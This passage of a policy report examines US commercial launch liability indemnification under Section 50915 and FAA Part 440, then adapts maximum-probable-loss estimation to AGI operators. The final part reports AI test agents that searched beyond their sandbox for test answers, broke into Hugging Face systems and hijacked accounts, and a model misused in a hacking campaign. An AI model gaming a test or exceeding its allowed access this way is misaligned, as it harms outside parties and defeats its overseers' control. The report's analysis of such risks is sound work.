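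Section 50915 sets no timetable for the House of Representatives, which must pass the same resolution, so House leaders could delay a vote indefinitely. The resolution also approves the President's plan as a whole, so a Congress that wanted to pay only half the proposed amount would need a new plan or an ordinary bill.

### Why "indemnification" gets quotation marks

A space lawyer writing for Ground Based Space Matters jokes that space lawyers must put "indemnification" in quotation marks, because Congress would have to vote to fund the payments and might not. The lawyer has never understood why launch companies like the provision so much, but suggests that forcing the executive branch to ask for the money may be better than nothing.

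The lawyer gives the example of a foreign company that launches from the United States with $100 million of insurance and causes more than $1 billion in damage. Congress might not want to spend public money on a foreign operator's losses, but if the victims were Americans, a refusal would hurt them as well as the company, and many members would find that hard to defend.

*U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, a 2025 study by Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield of the law firm Pillsbury, reports that insurers have long assumed the government would pay these claims. The insurers may well be right about a sympathetic case, but payment would still be less certain than coverage under a policy, because neither the licensee nor the victims could sue to make Congress pass the resolution approving payment.

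The condition also keeps the FAA within the Anti-Deficiency Act, the federal ban on unfunded commitments. The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee thinks the FAA is inconsistent because it cites the act when it refuses to take responsibility for injured government workers from the first dollar, yet accepts responsibility for claims above the insurance, which are just as unfunded. But for those larger claims, the FAA has committed only to preparing a funding request, so the government owes nothing until Congress acts. An unconditional promise to cover injured workers would create a debt as soon as one of them won a claim.

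### The federal cap in October 2026

Inflation has raised the cap on the second tier from $1.5 billion to about $4.18 billion. The consumer price index for all urban consumers stood at 337.511 in October 2026, the latest month available in early December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The bureau's historical *Consumer Price Index* table puts it at 121.1 in January 1989. The cap is therefore:

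$1.5 billion × 337.511 ÷ 121.1 = $4.18 billion

The GAO put the cap at about $2.7 billion in 2012 and estimated it at $3.1 billion for 2017. In the first section's example of $5 billion in claims against SpaceX, the newer cap would leave the liable party paying about $320 million instead of about $1.5 billion.

Section 50915 does not specify a price index. It adjusts the cap for inflation after 1 January 1989, and starting from the December 1988 index would give a cap of $4.20 billion, so the choice of starting month hardly matters. The end date could matter more, because the section does not specify whether the adjustment stops at the accident, the judgment or the payment. Five years of litigation with 3% annual inflation would add about $670 million to the cap.

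A bigger problem in the same section is that it adjusts the limit on payments for inflation but limits the President's compensation plan to $1.5 billion for a single event, with no mention of inflation. Ground Based Space Matters describes the plan's limit as inflation-adjusted too. Congress probably intended that, since otherwise the special Senate procedure could be used to approve little more than a third of the money the section allows. But opponents of a payment could insist on the literal wording. Congress would then have to provide anything above $1.5 billion through an ordinary law, which a minority of senators could block.

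### Three losses with the same insurance

The table shows who would pay for three hypothetical accidents. In each one, the MPL is $100 million, the licensee is insured for exactly that amount, the cap is $4.18 billion, and courts have upheld all the claims.

| Total claims | Insurer | United States, if Congress approves the full amount | Liable party, if Congress approves | Liable party, if Congress votes nothing |
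| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | $60 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | nothing | $900 million |
| $6 billion | $100 million | $4.18 billion | $1.72 billion | $5.9 billion |

Congress plays no role in the $60 million accident. If the limit on the compensation plan were applied literally to the $6 billion accident, the federal share would fall to $1.5 billion and the liable party would owe $4.4 billion.

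If Congress appropriates no money after the $1 billion accident, the victims keep their court judgments and the licensee still owes them $900 million, but how much they collect depends on what the company owns. If they could collect only $200 million from it and no one else was liable, they would receive $300 million in all, or 30 cents per dollar awarded. Neither section 50915 nor the FAA's rule specifies how to divide the money when there is too little to pay everyone, so victims who won their cases early might collect in full and leave little for the rest.

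The licensee's customers, contractors and subcontractors would also lose their protection, because the federal tier covers successful claims against them. A court might find a small valve supplier jointly responsible for the accident. With the launch company bankrupt, the victims' lawyers would have a strong incentive to pursue the supplier and the satellite's owner for whatever they could pay.

### Who owes the money above the cap

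The FAA has told Congress that responsibility for losses above the cap returns to the licensee or another legally liable party. Cackley, testifying to Congress for GAO, said the launch company is responsible for this third tier and that federal law does not require the company to insure it. Tolliver and colleagues also assign it to the licensee. The FAA's version is more precise, since a court could hold the satellite's owner or a supplier liable instead.

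Section 440.5(c) of the FAA's regulations contains a clause that begins "The licensee has no liability" and goes on to describe third-party claims above the cap. Read alone, the clause seems to cancel the licensee's debt for those claims, which would contradict the preceding account.

The rest of the provision gives the clause a different meaning. Section 440.5(c) makes the licensee ultimately responsible for losses that the United States suffers, "except to the extent that" one of four conditions applies. The clause is the last of these conditions, so it excuses a licensee that is not liable for the claims above the cap, perhaps because a court held only the satellite's owner liable. Nearly the same words appear in section 440.17, in a list of situations in which a duty to reimburse the government "does not apply", where they can only describe a condition.

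Section 50915 does not limit what victims can recover from a liable company either, so the FAA's account of the third tier is the better reading. The agency could easily remove the doubt, though, by changing the clause to "the licensee is not legally liable".

Another of the four exceptions matters if Congress refuses to pay. It relieves the licensee of responsibility to the government for third-party claims between the insured amount and the cap, but only if those claims are "payable" under section 50915. Claims that Congress has declined to fund are arguably not payable. If victims had also won damages from the government, the licensee might have to reimburse the government as well as pay the victims who had sued the company directly.

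### When a foreign government claims

A foreign government's claim under the Liability Convention goes to the United States through diplomatic channels rather than through an American court. Congress would still control the money, but the obligation to pay does not depend on its vote, and refusing to pay what the country owed would breach the treaty.

Suppose the $6 billion accident happened entirely in Mexico. The $4.18 billion cap would not reduce what the United States owed Mexico, though the licensee's insurance should contribute the first $100 million. If another country had jointly carried out the launch, Mexico could still demand the full amount from the United States, because the Convention makes each joint launching state liable for all the damage. The United States would then have to seek the other country's share.

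It is less clear how much the government could recover from the licensee. Section 50915 covers claims against the licensee, its customers, their contractors and passengers, but Mexico's claim would be against the United States. Read literally, the section would not apply, and neither would the exception in section 440.5(c) for claims payable under it. The government could then ask the licensee for all $5.9 billion above the insurance, including the $4.18 billion that the government itself might have paid if the victims had sued the licensee.

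That would be a strange result for a scheme meant to protect launch companies from ruin, and an administration might never try it. But the wording does not rule it out for a licensee planning to fly over other countries. The FAA could remove this uncertainty by stating that the exception also covers treaty claims up to the cap.

A court might find that a careful launch company owed nothing, even though the treaty would still make the United States pay for damage on the ground. The clause about a licensee with no liability would then matter above the cap, because it would leave the loss with the government.

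### Harm caused by wilful misconduct

The Secretary of Transportation may not pay any part of a claim that results from the licensee's wilful misconduct. Neither section 50915 nor Part 440 defines the term. Lawyers generally use it to mean deliberate wrongdoing or conscious disregard of a known danger. A careless design error would therefore not normally count, but launching after knowingly disabling the flight safety system might.

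The FAA's rule has a different test. It bars payment for harm caused by the wilful misconduct of "the party seeking payment", whoever that is. The two tests can give opposite results:

| Who committed the misconduct | Who asks for federal payment | Section 50915 | FAA's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch company | Launch company | Barred | Barred |
| Launch company | Innocent satellite owner | Barred | Allowed |
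| Supplier | Supplier | Allowed | Barred |
| Supplier | Innocent launch company | Allowed | Allowed |

In the second row, the statute should prevail because an agency cannot make a payment that Congress has prohibited. The innocent satellite owner would lose its federal protection because of something the launch company did. The FAA's test is fairer to that owner, but only Congress can make it effective.

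The exclusion stops taxpayers from rescuing a company that knowingly caused a disaster, but it may hurt the victims more than the company. After the $1 billion accident, the victims would have to collect $900 million from a company that may not have it, just as if Congress had voted no money. They could even be worse off, because the waivers between launch participants do not cover wilful misconduct. The owner of a lost $300 million satellite could therefore also sue and compete with the townspeople for the company's remaining assets.

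Congress could avoid this by letting the government pay victims first and then seek repayment from the licensee, an option Section 50915 does not provide.

### Payment from the first dollar

Under section 50915, the government can pay claims that do not exceed the required insurance if the policy excludes the risk and the Secretary decides that such an exclusion is usual for that type of insurance. The FAA considers an exclusion usual only if coverage for the risk is unavailable at reasonable rates.

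Under the FAA's rule, the government is also to pay eligible claims from the first dollar up to the cap once the required policy period has ended. So in the earlier example, where a stranded rocket stage hits a house after two months, the owner's claim could go to the federal tier with no private insurance beneath it. Section 50915 contains no explicit exception for expired policies. The FAA presumably treats the required insurance as zero once the licensee no longer has to carry any, which is a reasonable reading, but one that nobody has challenged in court.

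In both cases the money still depends on Congress.

### Nuclear payloads

The clearest example of an excluded risk is nuclear material, which spacecraft have used in small amounts for decades. NASA's Perseverance rover runs on a generator that makes electricity from the heat of 4.8 kilograms of decaying plutonium oxide. Engineers are also designing reactors to power bases on the Moon or propel spacecraft to Mars, and private companies may want to launch these reactors.

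Tolliver and colleagues list contamination, accidental chain reactions and unusually long periods of liability among the risks that space insurance generally leaves out. They also found that existing government schemes fit poorly. The Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool for nuclear accidents, was designed around large power stations on the ground. Another law lets the government indemnify contractors doing hazardous defence work, but it could exclude a commercial mission with no link to defence.

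In 2024, the Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee asked the FAA to state in its regulations that the government would cover nuclear claims against launch companies from the first dollar. The coverage would apply to payloads that the FAA had approved in coordination with other regulators. The committee argued that a licensee cannot buy insurance up to its MPL if no insurer offers it. It also cited a 2019 presidential memorandum encouraging the use of nuclear systems in space and the strict safety analysis that such payloads must pass.

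Its argument about insurance is sound. Requiring a launch operator to buy cover that does not exist would effectively ban the launch, which would contradict the government's policy. The safety argument is weaker, because a thorough review makes an accident less likely but provides no money for the victims if one happens.

The requested amendment would also change less than it appears to, because Section 50915 already permits first-dollar payment for usual exclusions, as the committee acknowledges. The FAA could declare in advance that the nuclear exclusion is usual, so that each licensee would not have to prove it, but payment would still require an appropriation.

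The committee did not raise a gap in how the law handles small nuclear accidents. If the $60 million accident from the table included $50 million of radioactive contamination, the insurer would pay $10 million for the ordinary damage, and the excluded $50 million would be eligible for federal payment. But the President must submit a compensation plan only when total liability may exceed the required insurance, which is $100 million here. The Secretary could pay if Congress provided the money, but nobody would be required to ask Congress for it.

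The FAA could argue that the required insurance for an excluded risk is zero and that any nuclear claim therefore exceeds it. It would be clearer if Congress required a plan whenever a court upholds a claim that falls under a usual exclusion.

Money set aside beforehand would help victims more than either change. Tolliver and colleagues include a trust fund among the reforms that industry participants and regulators have suggested, and section 50915 already allows payment from money Congress has appropriated in advance. Such a fund would matter more for a nuclear launch, because there may be no private insurer to pay the first claims while Congress decides.

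## Deciding whether the federal tier should continue

The federal tier will expire on 30 September 2028 unless Congress acts. Congress can renew it for a few more years, make it permanent, charge launch companies for it, shrink it or let it end. So far, Congress has always renewed it.

A lapse would hurt new companies first, because licences that companies applied for before the deadline would keep the federal tier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA's newer licences can each cover many launches from several sites. SpaceX could therefore keep flying with federal protection, while a start-up that applied a month late would have none.

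### Ten renewals

Congress has extended the tier ten times, for periods ranging from one year to almost nine. The first extension, in 1992, caused little controversy, according to the FAA's 2002 study. By 1999, people were arguing publicly over whether the industry still needed the tier. House and Senate negotiators could not agree on a longer extension, so Congress added a single year. Two more extensions followed in 2000, and the second required the FAA's study. *Public Law 108–428* (2004) extended the tier to 2009 and required another study, this one by an independent nonprofit.

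Congress also let the tier expire twice, at the end of 2012 and at the end of 2013, and extended it afterward each time, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*.

The expiry date was supposed to make Congress reconsider the tier regularly. But the latest renewal was part of one section of an 1,813-page defence bill, as SpaceNews reported. Congress has changed some details, such as extending the tier's protection to passengers in 2015. It has never changed the real value of the cap or asked companies to pay for the protection.

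### Whether American companies need it to compete

Launch companies told the FAA in 2001 that foreign rivals used the federal tier's expiry date against them when selling launches. They warned that a weaker tier would deter investors and contractors and send customers abroad. The FAA's industry advisory committee wanted Congress to make the tier permanent, or at least extend it for ten years. When Congress passed the 2015 extension, the president of the Satellite Industry Association called the tier "needed for the global competitiveness" of American launch companies, according to Via Satellite's *SIA Praises Congress for Extending Commercial Space Launch Indemnification* (2015).

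The federal tier also covers claims against launch customers. Several customers told GAO that without it they might be more likely to choose a launch company whose government offered a guarantee. Suppliers might raise their prices or leave the business.

The cost of extra insurance appears small compared with the differences in launch prices that GAO found in 2012. Customers said that similar launches cost $40 million to $60 million in China, $80 million to $100 million with the French company and about $120 million in the United States. Liability insurance cost about 1% of the amount covered, or less. At 1%, raising cover from the average requirement of $82 million to $500 million would add about $4.2 million, or 3.5%, to the American price, although insurers might charge a higher rate for that much cover.

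The record since then also fits poorly with the industry's argument. American companies carried out 16% of the world's commercial launches from 2002 to 2012, and none in 2011. In 2025 they carried out 217 of 329, or about two-thirds. The federal tier was much the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the change. The two counts may not be fully comparable, since many recent launches carried SpaceX's own satellites. But a foreign government's guarantee would have been very unlikely to draw those launches away from SpaceX.

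None of this proves that ending the tier would be harmless, because it could hurt a small company with tight margins and nervous customers even if it barely affected SpaceX.

### What other governments offer

Most of the foreign guarantees are more generous than the American one on paper. The table compares them for launches.

| Country | Operator's share | Government's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
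| United States | The MPL, up to $500 million | Up to about $4.18 billion more, if Congress appropriates it |
| France | €60 million | Everything above that |
| United Kingdom | Up to a limit in each licence | Losses above the operator's limit |
| China, in studies from 2006 or earlier | $100 million | Everything above that |
| Russia, in studies from 2006 or earlier | $80 million for the small Start rocket, $300 million for Soyuz and Proton | Everything above that |

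French law has required €60 million of launch liability insurance since 2010, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That was about $75 million at the 2012 exchange rate, close to the average American requirement at the time. Government protection therefore began at about the same level of losses for an average American launch as for a French one, but the American protection was capped and not guaranteed.

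Britain made the most recent change, passing an act at the end of 2025 that requires every launch operator's licence to limit the operator's liability to the state, which could previously be unlimited. *Regulatory developments in the space race* (2026), by the insurance broker Gallagher, attributes the wider British reforms to worries about competitiveness. This somewhat supports the American industry's case, since a government without a firm limit on operators' liability thought it needed one.

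The Chinese and Russian figures describe the competition American companies faced in the 2000s and are a poor guide to either country's law today. As of 2014, GAO knew of no commercial launch accident anywhere whose third-party claims had reached a government's share, so no government's promise to pay had faced a real test.

### How much private insurers could take over

The best case for a smaller federal tier comes from GAO's 2014 testimony. The FAA required an average of about $82 million of third-party cover, with requirements for individual licences ranging from about $3 million to $267 million. Insurers were generally willing to sell about $500 million for a single launch, and one thought $1 billion might be possible. For an average launch, insurers could therefore have covered roughly the first $400 million of the federal share.

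Insurers had several reasons to limit cover to about $500 million. Only a few companies sold it, and brokers estimated worldwide premiums for space liability at about $25 million a year. At that rate, a single $500 million claim would use up 20 years of premiums. Some insurers and brokers expected a large loss to raise prices and reduce capacity, possibly below the MPL. The FAA might then have to require less insurance, leaving taxpayers with more of the risk. One risk expert thought higher prices would instead attract new insurers.

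The $500 million figure is probably still about right for one launch. The FAA has required that amount for Starship, and SpaceX has kept flying, so it must have bought the insurance or proved its ability to pay in some other way. But because of inflation, $500 million today is worth roughly what $350 million was in 2013. The gap between required and available cover also seems to remain, since in 2024 the Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee put typical MPLs at around $100 million.

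It is less certain that insurers could offer $500 million to the whole industry. The committee doubted that every licensee could buy even $300 million to $400 million. More recent market reports mostly concern satellite insurance, but the same few insurers often cover both satellites and liability. Gallagher's *Space Insurance Market Update Q1 2025* (2025) describes a few insurers cutting capacity and one leaving the space market. Excluding SpaceX's launches of its own Starlink satellites, the share of launches with satellite insurance has fallen from about 60% in 2020–2021 to barely 20%, according to figures from the broker Marsh in Forrester (2025), *Satellite insurance sector suffering*.

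Insurance capacity has also dropped quickly before. According to an older FAA report, stated capacity for all kinds of space insurance fell from $1.3 billion in 1999 to $840 million in 2002. If Congress replaced part of the federal tier with compulsory insurance, it would need a plan for similar drops.

### The case against free protection

Opponents regard the tier as a subsidy that the industry no longer needs. In 2002 the FAA found that the expendable rocket business was mature by some measures, and that insurance had become cheaper and more plentiful since 1988. The agency also pointed to other industries that had predicted disaster when regulators made them prove they could pay for accidents. Fuel retailers had expected the rules for underground tanks to bankrupt them, but by 2002 a tank cost about $400 a year to insure.

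Fuel tanks are much easier to insure than rockets because there are so many of them and their leaks produce plenty of claims data, but the state funds that paid for some of those leaks offer a more useful comparison. The Environmental Protection Agency found that these funds slowed the growth of private insurance by taking customers from insurers. The federal launch tier may have a similar effect, since companies have little reason to buy cover that the government offers free. One broker told GAO that no launch company had ever sought more than $500 million of private cover.

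The tier may also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, although the FAA saw no sign of this. A launch company already has good reason to keep its rocket from exploding, but some precautions mainly protect the public. For example, a flight path that avoids a town may mean carrying less cargo, and a company that expects taxpayers to pay for a disaster has less reason to choose that path. The FAA's safety rules then have to require precautions that companies might otherwise have taken for fear of liability.

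Ending the tier would improve incentives much more for rich companies than for poor ones. In the earlier example of a $1 billion accident with $100 million of insurance, a company with $50 million of assets could lose only $50 million if there were no federal tier, and its victims would go without the other $850 million unless someone else were liable. A company with $100 billion of assets could pay the full uninsured $900 million. Congress could therefore withdraw the tier from the largest companies with less risk to victims than withdrawing it from small ones, though it would have to decide what to do about the largest companies' customers and suppliers.

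A further objection is that each renewal appears to cost nothing, because agencies record no obligation for launch accidents until Congress appropriates money. But ending the tier would not remove all of the government's exposure, because the space treaties would still apply.

### What the protection costs on average

The invented rocket from the worked example gives a sense of the expected cost. With a $90 million MPL, only the 300-casualty accident exceeds the insurance. It would cost $900 million and has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the average federal cost per launch is:

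($900 million − $90 million) ÷ 100 million = $8.10

If the MPL were $30 million, the government would also pay $60 million after a 30-casualty accident, which has a probability of 9 in 100 million. That adds $5.40, and the government's larger share of the 300-casualty accident adds another $0.60, for a total of $14.10.

| Average federal cost | $90 million MPL | $30 million MPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
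| Per launch | $8.10 | $14.10 |
| Per year, with 217 launches | about $1,760 | about $3,060 |
| Per year, with 10,000 launches | $81,000 | $141,000 |

Insurers charge far more than these small sums. The rocket's average loss within its $90 million of insurance is $63 per launch, but a 1% premium would be $900,000, about 14,000 times as much. Insurers have to pay their staff, earn a profit and hold capital against a very large claim. They also have almost no accident data, so they cannot safely base a price on a modeled risk of 1 in 10 million.

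By the same arithmetic, a larger insurance requirement looks like very poor value. If Congress required $500 million of cover for this rocket, the average federal cost would fall from $8.10 to $4.00. At a 1% premium, the extra $410 million of insurance would cost $4.1 million per launch, or $1 million for every dollar taxpayers saved.

The federal cost could be much higher if the model is wrong. The launch record is far too short to rule out a 1 in 10,000 probability of the 300-casualty accident. At that probability, the average federal cost would rise to $81,000 per launch, or about $17.6 million a year at 217 launches. At 10,000 launches a year, the country should expect an average of one such accident and $810 million in federal costs each year.

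The dispute is over who should pay if the maximum probable loss model is wrong. The government can spread a huge loss across all taxpayers, and it sets the safety rules and runs the calculation. But the company designs the rocket and supplies the failure probabilities, and it has too little reason to get those probabilities right if it pays nothing above its insurance.

### The alternatives

In 2002 the FAA assessed ten options for keeping or changing the regime against five goals. The existing regime served four of them: adequate insurance, competitiveness, a strong industry and a framework that launch customers already knew. Including familiarity as a goal made the comparison somewhat unfair, since any major reform would fail it. Only ending the federal tier met the fifth goal, making launch companies and their partners bear the full cost of accidents.

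The FAA also judged that several replacements, including a trust fund, would support competitiveness, even though companies had told it that a trust fund would harm it. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the agency's admission that it could not measure how much the existing tier helped companies compete.

A **trust fund** would collect a fee for each launch and pay claims above the insurance. Victims would not have to wait for Congress, but the fund would take a long time to fill. To raise $4.18 billion in ten years, ignoring interest, it would need about $1.9 million per launch at 217 launches a year, or $418,000 per launch at 1,000. If a major accident happened in the second year, the fund would still lack most of that money.

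A fair fee would have to reflect the part of the risk profile beyond the MPL, so basing the fee on the MPL, as the FAA suggested, would be a mistake. If the invented rocket's worst accident hurt 3,000 people instead of 300, its MPL would stay at $90 million, but the average federal cost would rise from $8.10 to $41.80, even with the cap.

An **industry pool** would make launch companies share one another's losses, as nuclear plant operators do. It would not spread the risk much, because SpaceX conducts about five out of six American launches. Smaller companies might also object to paying for a Starship accident, and SpaceX might object to paying for the failures of untested rockets.

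**Catastrophe bonds** would raise money from investors, who would lose some or all of it after a major accident and otherwise get it back with interest. The money would be available at once, and investors could demand less interest from safer companies. But the bonds would be expensive. Bonds covering earthquakes in Japan paid 4 to 4.5 percentage points above a standard bank rate. On $500 million, that would be $20 million to $22.5 million a year, almost as much as the world's total premiums for space liability. Launch bonds should pay less if investors believe that launch disasters are rarer than earthquakes, but investors would face the same lack of data as insurers.

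Replacing the federal tier with tax breaks for insurance would keep the government from having to pay claims, but the tax breaks would cost the Treasury money every year, while the tier has so far cost it nothing.

**More compulsory insurance** would shift some risk back to the companies. The FAA opposed increasing MPLs because of the cost, and said that an MPL close to $500 million might raise doubts about whether a launch was safe enough. Yet it now licenses Starship with a $500 million insurance requirement.

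The FAA also considered **a permanent tier with a smaller cap** of $1 billion. This would give companies the certainty they want and reduce what taxpayers might pay, but the agency admitted that the figure was arbitrary. It would also remove the deadline that has prompted most of the studies, though Congress has made little use of them.

Congress could instead renew the tier but make companies pay a share of the claims above their insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, the administration proposed something similar for terrorism insurance, with the government paying 80% of the first $20 billion of claims and 90% of the rest. If a launch company had to pay 10% of the federal share, the invented rocket's worst accident would cost the company $81 million. That would give a large company a reason to check its estimates. A small company might be unable to pay, so Congress would have to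 let victims collect the full amount from the government first.

Any direct charge would need new legislation, because the law forbids the FAA to collect launch fees without specific authority. In June 2025 the Senate considered a fee based on payload weight, according to the Congressional Research Service, to fund the FAA's space office and better management of the airspace around launches. Payload weight would be a poor basis for an insurance charge, since a light satellite launched over a city can endanger far more people than a heavy one launched over the ocean.

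Before choosing among these options, Congress needs the review of probability thresholds and federal costs that GAO has been requesting since 2018. In 2028, Congress could renew the tier for a year or two and make any longer extension depend on the FAA finishing the review.

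## Estimating a maximum probable loss for an AGI operator

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical AI system that matches or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. An AGI operator is the company or contractor that trains or runs such a system. In an AI version of the launch regime, the operator would be the licensee.

A regulator would struggle to use that definition to decide who needs a licence. A rocket launch is easy to identify, but experts could argue for years over whether a system had reached AGI while its operator kept running it. A measurable stand-in would work better. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for software efficiency.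 Such a threshold would probably include some systems that fall short of AGI, but those can cause large losses too.

The table lists the main inputs to the launch calculation and the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Input | Rocket launch | AGI operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of activity | One launch or reentry | One year of training, testing and use |
| Failures | Engine faults, straying flights, break-ups | Harmful actions by the system, misuse by other people, defects shared by many copies |
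| Probabilities | Flight records and engineering estimates | Test results, incident reports, expert opinion |
| People exposed | People near the launch site or under the flight path | Anyone the system or its users can reach |
| Harm model | Debris impacts and explosions | Separate models for data theft, outages, physical damage and disease |
| Price of harm | $3 million per casualty, plus property damage | The same, plus prices for lost data and interrupted business |

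### The unit of activity

The FAA sets its threshold per launch. An AI regulator could set one per training run, per release or per year of operation.

A training run has a definite beginning and end, and Trout would charge developers a fee for each one. But much of the harm could come later, when people use the model. A release has a clear date, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A year of operation includes training, internal use and public use, and matches the usual length of an insurance policy.

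A yearly threshold is also harder for an operator to game. Suppose the threshold were 1 in 10,000 per release, and an operator released ten versions in a year, each insured up to its own MPL. The chance of a loss above the insurance that year could then be about 1 in 1,000. A yearly threshold would set a single limit on that chance, however many versions the operator released.

The drawback is that the operator's systems may change a great deal within the year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) can finish doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. The regulator would therefore need the power, as the FAA has, to revise an MPL while the licensed activity continues.

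### When cover would have to start

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents running on its models, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of the models was a research prototype it never meant to release.

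Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder had accessed internal datasets and credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

OpenAI found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Martin, 2026) reported that the models had accessed a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May, before the incident.

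The safest time to start cover is the beginning of training, or at the latest the first time a system can run programs. Cover that began only when a company released a model would never have applied to the prototype, and cover that began with the July test would have missed the accounts hijacked in May. The rule should apply even when the operator believes the system is isolated, because OpenAI had tried to isolate these agents.

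The FAA requires separate insurance for ground work before a launch, and an AI regulator could likewise set separate amounts for testing and customer use. The amount for testing should not automatically be lower. In one test, OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which may have made the test more dangerous than ordinary use.

The end date for cover is harder to set. The required cover for an orbital launch ends about 30 days after the payload separates. Cover for a model that exists only on its operator's computers could reasonably end when the operator deactivates and encrypts it, as OpenAI did with the prototype. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, there is no comparable end point because other people can run copies indefinitely.

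### Failures, victims and prices

An AI operator could list its failure scenarios as a launch applicant does, but some would involve other companies. Trout and colleagues warn that agents from different businesses could trigger one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

Any list would also miss something. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed insurers' record with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers had priced known dangers fairly well, even under great uncertainty. The ruinous losses came from dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 2001 and long business closures during a pandemic.

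Launch analysts can find the people at risk on a map, but distance gives little protection from an AI system that can reach people through computer networks. Before OpenAI's test, an analyst would have had little reason to list a Modal customer among those at risk.

The launch MPL counts only bodily injury and property damage, so it would leave out most of what Hugging Face had to pay for. An AI version would have to include some purely financial losses, and the regulator would need to decide which. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, with only $56 billion of that from lost lives and property. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover.

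An operator would not owe all of that. American courts often refuse to compensate people for financial losses when they have suffered no injury or property damage, so an MPL should exclude many of those losses. Liability for the direct losses is also unsettled. Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, notes that standard cyber policies do not make clear who is liable when an AI system hacks another without human instruction.

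A regulator could start by valuing each death or injury at the FAA's figure of $3 million, although that figure is out of date. At that value, an engineered disease that killed 100,000 people would cost $300 billion. Setting a price on human extinction, which some researchers consider a possible result of advanced AI, would not be useful because nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation.

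### Why rockets are easier to simulate

The FAA can simulate launch accidents because the physics of falling debris is known. Gravity and air resistance restrict where debris can land, and one rocket can produce only a limited amount of it.

An AI agent can change its plan when something blocks it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test, and they searched far beyond the computers OpenAI had set aside for them. An analyst simulating that behavior would have to predict what the system would try. Running the real system would give a better answer, but it could also cause losses, as it did in July.

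Misuse also depends on other people's choices. Trout and colleagues describe a November 2025 case in which Chinese state-backed hackers reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, against dozens of targets. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The chance of another such campaign depends partly on what the hackers want and how well their targets defend themselves, which Anthropic doesn't control.

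Many copies of a model can also fail together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering, and the company had to reverse it a week later.

Suppose 1,000 businesses each run a copy of one model, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If the copies fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures in a year is just over 1 in 10 million, so the MPL at that threshold is $10 million. If a shared defect makes all the copies fail together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 billion loss. The average loss is $1 million a year in both cases, but the MPL is a hundred times larger when the copies fail together.

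Real systems probably fall in between. Most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another supplier, and developers often fix flaws quickly. But nobody knows how strongly the failures are linked. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of six tests of whether a risk is insurable, and losses from a widely shared model may have no such bound.

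Simulation would work better for an AI system with a narrow physical job. If a contractor used one to run a chemical plant, analysts could model a leak, count the people downwind and price their injuries much as they do for a launch. They would still have to estimate how often the system would cause a leak.

### An invented loss curve

Suppose a regulator had a complete loss curve for one AGI operator. In this invented example, the yearly probability of a loss of at least $1 billion is 1 in 100, and a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely. For a loss of at least *x*:

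probability = 1/100 × ($1 billion ÷ *x*)

The MPL is the value of *x* at which this probability equals the threshold:

MPL = $1 billion × (1/100 ÷ threshold)

The table gives the MPL at three thresholds. It also shows how the MPL changes if every probability is a hundred times lower, and if the curve is steeper, so that a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely.

| Yearly threshold | Invented curve | Every probability 100 times lower | Steeper curve |
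| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 55,000 | $550 billion | $5.5 billion | $23 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $316 billion |

The 1 in 10 million threshold cannot sensibly carry over from a launch to a year of AI operation. On the invented curve, it gives an MPL of $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. It would also be much stricter than the launch rule, because a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the MPL on each of SpaceX's launches, at about 180 a year, adds up to about 1 in 55,000 for the year.

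On this curve, a hundredfold disagreement about probability produces a hundredfold difference in the MPL at any threshold, so a less demanding threshold would not settle the matter. At 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to insure $100 billion under one expert's estimate, which is 200 times the ceiling for launches. Under another's, it would have to insure $1 billion, a level of coverage that one insurer thought might be possible for a launch.

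Experts have disagreed almost this much before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Trout, who works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, uses the example to argue that insurers can price a new danger with little data. But the example also shows that two serious estimates can differ fiftyfold, even when engineers understand the physics of the machine.

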